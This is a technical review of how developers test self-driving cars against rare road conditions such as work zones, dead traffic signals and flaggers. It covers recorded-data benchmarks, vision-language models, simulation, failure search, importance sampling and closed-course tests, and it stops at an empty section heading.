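Waymo has published a dataset, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), that tests recognition indirectly, through the path the software chooses. It contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, selected from the company's driving logs. Each has video from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a simple route command such as "go left". The software has to predict where the car should go over the next five seconds.

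Waymo found the segments using automatic rules and a language model, followed by human review. In one batch of about 6.4 million miles, the automatic step kept 6,888 miles and reviewers kept roughly 30 per cent of those, or 0.03 per cent of the total. The 11 categories include construction, debris and special vehicles. But the rules rely on labels from Waymo's own detection and mapping software, so they could miss the cases a tester would most want, such as a work zone that the software failed to detect.

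Predicted paths are usually scored by their average distance from the path the recorded car took. This works badly when there are several good options. If the recorded car passed a fallen ladder on the left, software that passed it safely on the right would get a poor score. Waymo therefore had trained raters grade three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10. Raters started at 10 and took off two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one point for needless braking or inefficiency.

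A predicted path gets the full grade of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. At 25 miles an hour or more, close enough means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. The limits shrink at lower speeds, down to half. Beyond them the score falls quickly:

score = r × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here r is the human grade and d is the larger of the sideways and lengthways errors, each divided by its limit. A path 1.2 metres to the side of one graded 10 would score 6.3 at three seconds. If it were back within the limits at five seconds, it would score 10 there, for an average of about 8.2. The lowest possible score is 4.

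By October 2025, the entries with published methods had scored between 7.54 and 7.99. Xu and colleagues found only a mild link between this human-rated score and average distance. WayNet was among the best entries on distance but well behind most others on the human-rated score. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of the field, also treats the new score as a complement to distance.

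The human-rated score is an improvement, but it is too coarse for work zones. A car 2.1 metres wide in the centre of a 12-foot lane has about 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so it could drift a metre, hit the cones and still get full marks. Because the minimum score is 4, a path into a trench can also score the same as a harmless path that the raters hadn't considered. Averaging across scenes hides these cases further. Most people would rather ride with a model that scores 8 in every scene than one that scores 10 in two-thirds of scenes and 4 in the rest, but both have the same average.

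### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Carmakers are interested in these models because their broad general knowledge might help with a sign or cone layout that never appeared in driving data. So far, the models have needed special training to do well.

Models are moderately accurate at ordinary sign-reading tasks. *SignReasoner* (2026) tested several models on describing traffic signs without extra training. The best reached 68.0 per cent accuracy, and one of the smaller models reached 48.3 per cent.

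Choosing a path has proved harder. Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, gave six models scenes from ROADWork. They counted a path as a failure if it was more than 50 pixels from the human driver's on average and ended more than 100 pixels away. The models failed on most of the paths in 70 to 82 per cent of the scenarios. Some of those failures may have been reasonable alternatives, because the test again measured distance from the human driver's path.

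*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted collisions instead. Without special training, GPT-5.2 proposed paths that ran into an obstacle in the image 17.4 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro did so 21.6 per cent of the time. According to the paper, the models could detect the cones but didn't use them to decide where to drive. Newer general models have since come out and may do better.

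Jiang's team then trained a much smaller model on work zones. After learning only from human paths, it had a collision rate of 14.7 per cent. They next taught it to explain the scene and state a direction, such as "steer left", before drawing a path, but the path disagreed with the stated direction about a fifth of the time. A final round of training rewarded agreement between the two. After that, the direction and path always matched, even when the path hit something, and the collision rate fell to 7.0 per cent.

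Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained a model to identify which side of the road the work zone was on. When it named a side, the answer matched a human description 92.7 per cent of the time. It named the opposite side in 5.2 per cent of the scenes and gave no answer in others. Giving no answer is a much safer error because the car can then slow down or request help, whereas a car that has the sides reversed may steer towards the workers.

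Hand signals need to be tested with video, because a still image of a raised hand could show an order to stop or the start of a wave. ROADWork's benchmarks leave out gestures by workers and police officers, though one of its sequences shows a worker turning a sign from "stop" to "slow" as a truck goes past. People would need to mark when each order in the video begins and ends, so that testers could measure how long the software takes to follow the change. Testers should also include cases in which a van hides the officer for a few seconds after an order to stop.

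### A signal with no light

Most recognition tests check whether the software detects something that is there. To recognise a dead signal, the software has to work out why no light is visible, because a working signal can look the same when it is hidden or washed out by glare.

*Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (2019) describes a research car whose software couldn't distinguish a dead signal from a hidden one. The software used a map to predict where signals should be and reported one of four states: none, off, red or green. It reported "off" for every mapped signal whose colour it couldn't recognise, including signals it had failed to find at all. The car sensibly slowed for "off" and stopped if necessary.

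*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives some support to that car's default. It reports that one traffic-light detector generally erred by missing lights and seldom confused red with green. It suggests that a car which knows where to expect a signal could treat a missing light as red. This would keep the car from running a red light hidden by a lorry, but in a blackout it would also leave the car waiting at every dark intersection.

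The car therefore needs to judge which explanation is more likely. Suppose one signal in 10,000 is dead and the camera misses the light at one working signal in 1,000. In a million approaches, the car would find no light at about 100 dead signals and 1,000 working ones, so "dead" would be right less than one time in ten. If a power cut then puts out half the signals in a district, "dead" becomes right almost every time there, even though the camera image may be identical.

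Software can look for clues beyond the signal, such as dark street lamps at night, other dead signals nearby, or drivers taking turns to cross. It can also wait, because a lorry blocking the view moves on and glare shifts as the car rolls forward. It has to wait anyway to recognise a flashing signal, which is dark about half the time. A faulty signal may switch to flashing as a warning, but *MalLight* (2024) points out that it can't do this in a blackout.

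A good test would record several seconds of video at the same intersection in each of four conditions: with the signal dead, with a lorry in front of a red light, with low sun behind the signal, and with the lamp turned away. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, because if ten signals in 10,000 are dead, software that never reports a dead signal is 99.9 per cent accurate. Testers should report separately how many dead signals the software recognises and how many working red lights it calls dead. They should set a far stricter limit on the second figure, because mistaking a red light for a dead signal can send a car into cross-traffic.

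Neither ROADWork's object list nor Waymo's 11 categories list dead signals specifically. Waymo's "others" category may contain some, but a developer can't get a score for dead signals from either dataset.

### From recognising to driving

A perfect recognition score would not show whether the car then drives correctly. Liu and colleagues' language model usually identified which side the work zone was on, but when they used the paths it drew, 2.25 per cent still ended on that side.

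They did better by having separate software generate 120 candidate paths and using the language model to help choose among them. The software alone produced a candidate within 10 pixels, on average, of the human driver's path in 87 per cent of the scenes. Choosing a worse candidate when a better one was available accounted for 53 per cent of the remaining error.

The full system reduced serious violations to 1.73 per cent. A violation was serious if the path hit something, ran too far into the work area or crossed a line of cones. Most scenes were easy, however. In the 137 scenes where the car would have committed a violation just by carrying on as it was, the system still failed 24.1 per cent of the time, which is far from acceptable. These are the scenes that resemble the freeway failures of 2026.

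The language model also took about three seconds to produce a complete answer on a workstation, and a car at 65 miles an hour travels about 90 metres in that time. The system could fall back on its other software in the meantime, but the test didn't score timing or speed, so a path between the cones counted as correct whether the car would take it at 20 miles an hour or 60. Because the images are recordings, a wrong turn doesn't change the next image, which still shows the road from where the human driver went.

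## Simulating rare road conditions

Unlike a test on recorded images, a closed-loop simulation has the software steer and brake a simulated car, and the software's next input depends on where the car went. A developer can see whether the car recovers, stops or drives on into the work area, without putting real workers at risk.

Developers can replay a recorded drive, alter it, search automatically for conditions that make the car fail, or generate whole scenes with a learned model. Scenes that depart further from a recording let developers test more conditions, but make it harder to know whether a real road would look or behave that way.

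### Replaying a recorded drive

Log replay starts from a recording of a real drive, including the sensor data, the car's movements and the positions of everything around it. Engineers place a simulated car where the real one was and let a new version of the software drive it. They then look for collisions, hard braking or stops, and compare the new path with the recorded one. If a car drove into a coned-off lane, replay is the quickest way to check whether the new software would do the same.

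Replay becomes less reliable as soon as the new software drives differently from the recorded car. If it brakes two seconds earlier, the truck behind follows its recorded path and hits it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. The camera images are also wrong, because they show the road from the recorded car's position. Engineers can rebuild the scene in three dimensions and render new views, but Waymo (2026) notes that these reconstructions break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the original. Some simulators avoid this problem by giving the planning software a list of objects instead of images, but they then don't test perception.

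Engineers can also replace the recorded drivers with simulated ones that react to the car. nuPlan, a public simulator built on recorded drives, offers this option. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) checked how many of the failures in nuPlan were real. They ran PDM-Closed, a leading research planner, on a standard set of drives and examined the 51 in which it scored below 60 per cent.

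In 20 of the 51 cases, the simulation had failed, either by placing the car off the road or too close to an obstacle at the start, or by making an object suddenly appear in front of the car. In another eight, simulated drivers did something unrealistically dangerous, such as running a red light. Ten were collisions with pedestrians, who could not react to the car, or with simulated drivers who ignored merging traffic. Only 13 were clear errors by the planner, such as getting stuck at a stop line.

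A developer who treated all 51 failures as software faults would have spent most of the repair effort on the simulator's quirks. Engineers can prevent this by checking each failure by hand, but they have less reason to check the passes, where an unrealistically easy simulation could hide a real fault.

### Altering the recording

A developer can take the road and starting positions from a recorded drive and add cones, a broken-down lorry or a dead traffic signal. Hallgarten's team modified nuPlan recordings in this way to create interPlan, a set of 80 scenarios. Ten contain a construction zone and ten a crash site, and the rest involve parked vehicles, jaywalkers and lane changes. The simulator gave each planner the positions of the objects, so the test measured only planning.

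PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 on ordinary drives, 42 on interPlan and 18 on interPlan's construction zones. None of the eight planners scored above 21 on construction zones, and four scored zero. PDM-Closed can shift sideways a little within its lane but cannot change lanes. This limitation did not show in its score on ordinary drives because they hardly ever required a lane change.

A planner got zero for a construction scenario if it either caused a collision or got stuck in front of the cones, so the score mixes dangerous failures with obstructive ones. With only ten sites, an average of 18 could mean that the planner handled two well and failed the other eight. These were research planners, and commercial ones may do better.

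Later work has made more scenarios of this kind. *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) uses a language model to alter recorded drives and describes interPlan as limited to a few hand-made scenarios. It gave PDM-Closed more freedom to move away from the centre of the lane and reports a mean score of 51.9 per cent on interPlan. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) builds a further test set from interPlan, again with construction zones and crash sites, and concentrates on situations from which a planner can recover. This suits comparisons between planners, but a safety test also needs situations that no planner can handle. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) found that scenarios with many obstacles also remained difficult for planners in CARLA, a simulator with artificial roads.

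When a tester alters a recorded drive, the surrounding traffic often doesn't respond to the change. If the tester puts cones across a lane, recorded cars that used the lane will drive straight through them. If the tester switches off the signals at an intersection, recorded drivers will still stop and go as they did when the lights worked. The self-driving car could follow them across and pass a test that it would fail in a real blackout. Simulated drivers that react to their surroundings only help if somebody has programmed them to merge before cones and take turns at dark signals.

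The recordings may also contain too little information about signals. *GRID-Planner* (2026) tests a new planner on nuPlan and interPlan but does not score red-light violations separately, because the available data on signal states was limited. A good result in these tests is therefore almost no evidence of how the planner would handle dead signals.

Developers can also easily make hundreds of altered drives that all test the same thing. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a critique of published test methods, describes a study in which only four of 52 scenarios were distinct. The other 48 differed only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive. Changing the colour of a parked van beyond the cones, for example, adds a test but probably teaches the developer nothing new about lane closures.

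### Searching for failures

In an automated search, the tester supplies a scenario, a list of things that may vary and a measure of how close the car came to failing. For a lane closure, the measure could be the smallest distance between the car and the work area. A search program runs the scenario, changes the cones, the light or the nearby truck, and keeps the changes that reduce the distance. After many rounds it produces a set of failures with the exact conditions for each.

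A program that searches for failures will use any easy way to make the car fail. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the search program learned to fill the scene with dense fog, which disabled the car's perception and made the car stop mid-drive. The failure was real within the simulator, but an engineer could have predicted it. Testers therefore limit what the program may change, or reward it for finding failures under likely conditions.

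In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried two search methods on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In their scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while the truck's software receives slightly wrong information about that vehicle's position. Adaptive stress testing learns by trial and error which sequences of position errors lead to a collision. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30 per cent of its attempts, uses the model to generate new attempts, and repeats.

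| Method | Runs | Runs ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | None found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 |

None of these percentages is the truck's crash rate. Adaptive stress testing found many collisions, but they resembled one another and depended on very unlikely errors. The diffusion method found fewer but more varied collisions, which depended on errors about as likely as ordinary random ones. The 2,000 random runs produced no collisions, but this doesn't prove that the truck is safe, because the true rate could still be as high as about one in 670, at 95 per cent confidence.

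Warner's team also sorted the diffusion method's nine collisions by cause. In four, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, so preventing such collisions calls for better position data or a larger gap. The planner could have avoided the other five, so improving it might prevent them.

Their main assumption is that the position error along the road has a standard deviation of one metre plus 2 per cent of the distance, or two metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. They meant this as a limit that a real sensor system should stay within, and did not measure a sensor. They also did not study the gap between simulation and real roads. The same search could shift the perceived positions of cones, but they did not try it. The truck developer Torc Robotics funded the work.

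Kodiak, another developer of self-driving trucks, uses a similar search tool called BreakPoint. Smith writes in *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns* that BreakPoint adds realistic errors that change over time to the signals inside the driving software, and steers its search towards errors that cause collisions. The search revealed that the perception software could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles in the road. If the software reports that a stalled lorry is moving at 20 miles an hour, the planner may start braking far too late.

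Smith says BreakPoint found the problem in minutes, while encountering it once on the road would have taken tens of thousands of miles of driving, by Kodiak's own estimate. The failure is specific and believable, but Smith gives no failure rate or test data. Kodiak feeds the results into a risk model that combines how often a truck meets a scenario, how likely it is to crash there and how severe the crash would be. The model counts missing evidence against the truck, which seems right for road conditions the truck has seldom met.

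Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, begins its search for failures with recorded video. Its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) introduces Meteor, a tool that looks for recurring failures, and Genario, which generates variations of them. For example, Meteor might identify small, low objects that blend into the road as objects the software may overlook. It then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes and checks whether the software does worse on them.

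Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, give the reasoning behind it. Training normally reduces a model's average error, so a scene that occurs once in a million drives has almost no effect, even if the model fails there every time. They propose to work on the worst scenario instead:

min over θ of [ max over s of E(error on variations of s) ]

Here θ stands for the model's settings, s for a type of scenario and E for the average. Meteor searches for the scenario type with the highest average error, and the developer then trains the model to reduce that error. Averaging within each type prevents one mislabelled image from dominating the search.

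Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the right tools can enumerate the long tail, which is a much stronger claim than their evidence supports. They count a failure as reproducible only if the software agent can name the scenario, but a detector may repeatedly fail at an odd combination of cone spacing and glare that fits no description the agent would propose. Mobileye has published examples but no measured results for either tool. Both tools mainly produce training data, so a developer who used them for testing would need to hold back some scenarios from training. Otherwise the model could do well just because it had trained on the test scenarios.

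### From failures to a failure rate

A search shows that a car can fail, but a developer also needs to know how often it would fail on the road. Suppose the car fails at one lane closure in 100,000. The simplest way to measure this is to draw simulated closures at random, as often as each kind occurs in reality, and count the failures. With n runs and a failure probability P, the typical relative error of the result is about:

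1 / √(n × P)

For a relative error of 10 per cent, n × P has to be 100, so the tester needs about 10 million runs to get about 100 failures.

Importance sampling reaches the same precision with far fewer runs. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution q, which contains many more dangerous closures than the real distribution p. Each failure then counts for less, in proportion to how much the tester over-represented it:

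P ≈ (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Each xᵢ is one simulated scenario, and F is 1 if the car fails and 0 otherwise. The weight is p/q.

Suppose the car fails only at night closures where cones are 80 feet apart and the old lane lines are still visible, and that it fails at half of these. If one real closure in 50,000 is like this, the overall failure probability is one in 100,000. The tester simulates these conditions in one run in five, so a tenth of all runs fail. Each failure has a weight of 1/50,000 divided by 1/5, or 1/10,000.

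When the weights are equal and failures make up a fraction f of the runs, the relative error is:

√((1 − f) / (n × f))

With f at one-tenth, the tester needs only 900 runs, instead of 10 million, for a relative error of 10 per cent. About 90 of the 900 should be failures, and 90 × 1/10,000 ÷ 900 again gives one in 100,000.

The tester must know p, the share of closures that have the dangerous arrangement. If that share is actually one in 5,000, the car fails ten times as often as calculated, but the results of the 900 runs would be the same. More runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

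For road works, p is mostly guesswork. Official layouts show how crews should place cones, but not how often they place them badly. Even at the 10,000 work-zone passages a day that Waymo reported in May 2026, a fleet would encounter an arrangement found at one closure in 50,000 only about once every five days. Measuring its frequency to within about 10 per cent would take roughly 100 sightings, or 500 days, and crews may have changed how they place cones by then.

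The estimate also goes wrong if q produces some kind of failure too rarely. In theory, q only has to be able to produce every failure that could happen on the road, but in practice it must produce each kind often enough for the tester to see it. Suppose toppled cones cause as many failures on the road as widely spaced ones, but q produces a failure with toppled cones only once in 100,000 runs. A test of 900 runs would then have a 99 per cent chance of missing these failures. If it did miss them, the estimate would be about half the true failure rate, and the calculated error would be misleadingly small.

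*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops an estimate with a guaranteed limit on its sampling error after a finite number of runs. This limit doesn't account for errors caused by a bad guess about p.

Another technique, subset simulation, breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. A tester might estimate how often the car passes within two metres of the work area, how often those cases come within one metre, and so on until the car enters the area. If there are five steps, each with a probability of one in ten, the failure has a probability of one in 100,000, but each step needs only a modest number of runs. Practitioners who commented for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already used similar techniques but named the large number of things that can vary in a scenario as a key limit.

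### An accelerated test and its successor

The best-known demonstration of accelerated testing is from the University of Michigan. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time and make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments. Most moments in traffic carry no risk, so the team kept only the critical ones in the training data, which removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps in one comparison. Training on the remainder produced effective adversarial drivers, whereas ordinary training failed.

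In their basic experiment, a simulated self-driving car travelled 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million tests with normal traffic and about one in 300 with the trained traffic. Importance weights converted the second figure into an estimate of the crash rate in normal traffic. Estimating that rate to within 30 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence, took 190 million tests in normal traffic and an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

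Unequal weights also increased the number of tests needed. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,400 tests would have been enough, but the experiment needed almost ten times as many. A tester who plans with the ideal formula should therefore expect to need far more runs than it predicts.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car in virtual traffic on two test tracks. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. With normal traffic, they would have needed more than 20 million tests on each track.

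Feng and colleagues describe the method as unbiased, meaning that on average it gives the same crash rate as their simulation of normal traffic. That rate matches the real one only if the simulated traffic is realistic. The study varied only the moving vehicles and the shape of the road, and included no cones, closed lanes or dead signals. They suggest that others could extend the method to further conditions by collecting large amounts of data about them, but such data are scarce for badly arranged work zones.

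Largely the same group has since added road works to its simulator. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) can create anything from a partial lane closure to a full road blockage. The simulated drivers slow down, merge or take another route, so they don't drive through added cones as recorded cars do. In one example, cones block the left lane of a two-lane highway and the car has to merge right.

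Sun's team ran about 6,000 tests of Autoware's planning software and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The planner received perfect information about signals and surrounding objects, so perception errors could not have caused the crashes. However, no road results confirm the estimate, and unrealistic simulated traffic may have caused some of the crashes. The team also did not give a separate rate for work zones, which a developer worried about lane closures would need.

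One crash in TeraSim is relevant to how self-driving cars behave when uncertain. A vehicle cut in front of the self-driving car, which braked to a complete stop. After the vehicle had gone, the self-driving car accelerated so cautiously that the driver behind ran into it.

### Generating scenes with a world model

A world model is a neural network that has learned from video how scenes look and change. A developer gives it a recording or a written description, and it generates sensor data for the car's software. The software chooses how to drive, and the world model generates what the sensors would pick up next. This repeats until the developer has a complete simulated drive through a scene that no car has recorded.

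Waymo announced a model for simulating road conditions on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). The company built it on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and adapted it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, rearrange the road and its users, or set the state of the traffic signals. That should let them switch off every signal along a street, although none of Waymo's published examples shows a blackout.

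Waymo says the model can also show what would have happened if a car had taken a different route, and that it stays realistic where reconstructions from recordings don't. It can turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car would detect in the same place. A developer could use this to test a strange work zone that somebody else filmed. The lidar data would still be an estimate by the model, because a dashcam doesn't record any.

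Waymo supported these claims with demonstrations but published no measurements of how closely the generated data match real sensor data. It acknowledged that stable quality becomes harder to maintain as a simulation gets longer, and said a more efficient version of the model can handle longer scenes. Sun and colleagues argue that in world models in general, road users behave less realistically and break the laws of physics more often as a simulation continues. Such errors would matter in a simulated work zone, where a car may wait a minute for a worker to turn a sign and the worker must not change into another object during the wait.

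One of Waymo's demonstrations shows a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water. Two months later, Waymo had the flooded-road problem that led to a recall, in which a car might slow down but not stop for flooding on a higher-speed road. The demonstration shows that Waymo could simulate a flood, but Waymo did not report how its driving software performed in it, so it is not evidence that Waymo had tested for this failure. To find the defect, testers would have had to simulate a flood on a faster road and decide in advance that slowing down was not enough.

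Generated video can also make a car fail for the wrong reason. If the image is blurred or a cone flickers, the software may make a mistake that it wouldn't make on a road. *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (2026) controls for this by comparing recorded scenes regenerated with their content unchanged to generated versions in which other road users look and move differently. A research planner did worse on the altered versions, so poor video quality alone is unlikely to explain the drop. However, the test was open-loop, so the planner's choices didn't affect what happened next.

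### The gap between simulation and the road

A developer can directly measure the gap between simulated and real sensor performance. An engineer records a real lane closure, rebuilds it in the simulator and runs the same detection software on both. Suppose the software detects the first cone at 80 metres in the simulation but at 60 metres on the road, because the real cones are dirty and their reflective bands are worn. At 65 miles an hour, the simulation gives the car 0.7 seconds too much time to react. The engineer can then add dirt and wear to the simulated cones, or delay the simulated detection. The engineer has to compare night, rain and low sun separately, because a simulator that is accurate in daylight may poorly reproduce headlights shining on wet cones.

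Many simulators represent the variation in human driving with a bell curve fitted to recorded traffic. The curve fits ordinary driving well but makes sudden braking and other extreme actions far too rare. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the curve understated the probability of extreme deviations by a factor of about 70,000 on average across the datasets studied.

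Chen and colleagues then simulated 35.3 million miles of human driving with the bell curve and got no crashes. At the real-world rate they used for comparison, about two crashes per million miles, there should have been about 70. A self-driving car tested among these simulated drivers would look safer than it is, because none of them would ever do anything very dangerous.

They replaced the bell curve with one in which extreme actions become rare more slowly:

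δ = (1 + σ/a)^(1/k)

δ is the probability that a driver's acceleration differs from the predicted value by more than σ standard deviations. The positive number a sets the scale, and the negative number k sets how quickly the probability falls. With this curve, the simulation produced 3.1 crashes per million miles, which is far closer to the real rate than zero. It is about 50 per cent above the real rate, but the difference is within statistical error.

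This is good evidence that a simulator can look realistic in normal traffic and still be wrong about crashes. It does not show that the new curve works around road works, because these crash rates are based on human driving on ordinary German motorways. Drivers merging late before a taper, or deciding who goes next at an intersection with dead signals, may behave quite differently. A simulator could also get the total number of crashes right while putting them in the wrong places.

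Simulated workers and pedestrians are often scripted to be too easy to avoid. In interPlan, pedestrians step out as the car approaches, at places such as bus stops where a driver might expect them, and always with enough time for the car to react. This makes comparisons between planners fair. But a real worker may step backwards over the cones while looking at an excavator. Developers need to know how the car behaves even when it can't avoid a collision, because braking early would still reduce the injury.

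Simulation still misses scenarios that nobody thought to generate. TeraSim can reveal a crash its designers did not expect, such as the cut-in followed by the rear-end collision, but it builds such sequences from events they programmed. A world model can generate a much wider range of scenes, but somebody still has to request the scene or supply the footage. Waymo's engineers thought of an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur, but a tester could try many such ideas without thinking of a worker's sign that the wind has turned to face the wrong way.

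Developers can estimate the size of this gap by checking, for each new failure on the road, whether the simulator's tests already included a similar situation and, if so, whether the simulated car also failed. If most new failures resemble nothing in the tests, developers need new sources of scenarios. If the tests included similar situations and the simulated car passed, the simulated sensors, simulated people or pass criteria are probably wrong, and adding more scenarios won't help much.

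## Closed-course tests and road tests with a backup driver

A simulation includes only the dirty or crooked cones that someone has modeled. To see how a whole car handles real cones, glare and brakes, developers stage road conditions on private tracks and then test on public roads with a backup driver at the wheel. On a track, they can choose a condition and repeat it without endangering the public. Public roads present conditions that nobody thought to stage, but the backup driver may take over before anyone learns what the car would have done.

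### Staging a closure, a dead signal or a worker

To test a lane closure, a track crew sets out signs and cones at measured positions but leaves the car's stored map showing the lane as open. Engineers send the car towards the closure at a set speed, record where it changes lane and how close it comes to the cones, then reset the scene and run it again. The test for a closed ramp is similar, but the car has to drive past the ramp and find another way, so the track needs a second route.

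To simulate a dead signal, the crew cuts power to the traffic lights at an intersection, and staff drive up on the other roads in an agreed order. A second run, with a lorry parked so that it hides a lit red signal, would show whether the car treats every light it can't see as a dead signal.

Testers can simulate debris, or a worker stepping into the lane, with a dummy on a low motorised platform. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes this method at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. A satellite receiver on the car reports the car's exact position, and the platform times its movement to create the planned conflict. If the car fails to stop, it can drive over the platform without damaging it. The receiver sends nothing to the car's software, so outsiders can test a commercial car without access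 to that software.

A flagger is harder to stage. A dummy can hold a sign but can't easily imitate a hurried wave, and a real person would have to stand in front of a car that might not stop. Peng (2019), in *Mcity ABC Test*, calls tests that need human participants a major challenge.

Space also limits what a closed course can test. Under the federal guidance, the warning signs and taper for a lane closure on a 65 mph freeway take up more than a mile, whereas Mcity's main urban road is 1,000 feet long. A track of that size is suitable for testing cars on city streets, but it could not hold a full copy of the freeway closures that Waymo's cars drove into.

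According to Peng, no track in 2019 could control weather and light for a large number of scenarios. Peng suggested running the scenarios by day and night and testing the sensors separately in rain and snow. This is practical, but it could miss a failure that appears only when the car has to change lanes beside wet, shiny cones.

### Setting the difficulty

A developer who knows the exact test in advance can tune the car to pass it. Peng (2020), in *Conducting the Mcity ABC Test*, therefore proposes to keep the details secret and give every car the same number of easy, moderate and hard cases. The boundaries depend on how fast the car would have to react and how hard it would have to brake:

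d = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here d is the distance the car needs to stop, v its speed, t its reaction time and a its deceleration. Peng sets the limit of what is possible at a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 0.65 g, where g is the acceleration of a falling object. Hard cases give way to moderate ones at 0.4 seconds and 0.41 g, and moderate to easy at 0.6 seconds and 0.23 g. Peng applied these boundaries to moving cars and pedestrians. For a box that suddenly comes into view in the lane, with no room to swerve, they work out as follows:

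| Car's speed | Impossible | Hard | Moderate | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 mph | Under 22 m | 22–37 m | 37–64 m | Over 64 m |
| 65 mph | Under 72 m | 72–117 m | 117–205 m | Over 205 m |

A tester can hide the box behind another vehicle that swerves away at the last moment. If that vehicle swerves 50 metres before the box, avoiding a collision is moderately difficult at 35 miles an hour and impossible at 65, so testers would learn little about the software from a collision at the higher speed. The easy cases require only ordinary braking. In data that Peng cites from 107 drivers, deceleration stayed below 0.23 g in 99 per cent of the cases where drivers slowed down.

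Peng would score safety as pass or fail, and "roadmanship" (driving as other road users expect) on a scale such as one to five stars. This seems too lenient at a dead signal, because a car that never set off would pass on safety and only lose stars. A time limit for setting off would be better.

### Road works in published test sets

Mcity's 2019 list of 50 scenarios includes cones, detours, unexpected road closures, work zones and people directing traffic. It has no separate scenario for a dead traffic signal. Mcity then chose 35 scenarios that matched major crash types and fitted its track, including most of those on road works. Its list of 16 scenarios for low-speed shuttles includes stationary obstacles but no work zones.

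Liu and colleagues' published version, the Driver Licensing Test, has 14 scenarios, none of which contains a work zone or a dead signal. Each scenario has between 33 and 84 cases, for a total of 723, and each case runs three times, for a total of 2,169 runs. A collision in any run fails the case, its scenario and the whole test.

In simulation, the open-source system Autoware passed six of the 14 scenarios. It failed 26 of the 33 cases in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, the scenario closest to a worker stepping out from behind cones. On the track, the team tried two scenarios on a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving. In one, a vehicle turned left across the Tesla's path, and in the other, a child-sized dummy crossed the road. The Tesla passed all ten cases at 20 miles an hour. With so few cases, its failure rate on such cases could still be as high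 as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so the track tests mainly show that the testing method works on a commercial car.

Liu and colleagues justify starting with ordinary driving by citing a study in which more than 90 per cent of self-driving cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. But the cars do most of their driving in ordinary conditions. If unusual conditions made up 5 per cent of the miles and 10 per cent of the crashes, they would be about twice as dangerous per mile as ordinary ones. Crash counts also leave out cars that stop and block a road. Mcity staff have since written in The Hill that the licensing test includes roughly 50 tests and hundreds of scenarios, so the full version may include road works.

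From 1 July 2027, a Chinese national standard will require makers of cars that do all the driving under set conditions to run simulation, track and road tests during development. According to Beijing Youth Daily's *自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验* (2026), third-party laboratories will then run confirmatory tests of all three kinds. The car must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* adds that the standard introduces a unified set of test scenarios and that 18 vehicle manufacturers helped to draft it.

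Beijing's city government has a list of general test items, the *智能网联汽车自动驾驶功能通用检测项目*. Its eight items include signals, obstacles, takeover by a person and the minimal risk condition, but none is specifically about road works or dead signals. The city economy bureau's draft standard for closed test tracks, *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范*, cites the national standard for traffic cones, which suggests that track tests will at least use cones.

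The United Nations approved a global regulation on automated driving in June 2026, and China's industry ministry describes its own standard as more detailed. The United States had no national driving test for self-driving cars in October 2024, when Transport Topics' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles* reported a call for one. Pennsylvania's transport department has a plan for work zones, *Testing Plan for the Safe Integration of Automated Vehicles into Work Zones* (2022).

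Companies publish much less about their own tracks. In 2019, the only developer's list of hardest cases that Peng knew of was Waymo's. It included wrong-way drivers and zigzagging joggers, but no road works.

### Looking for road works on public roads

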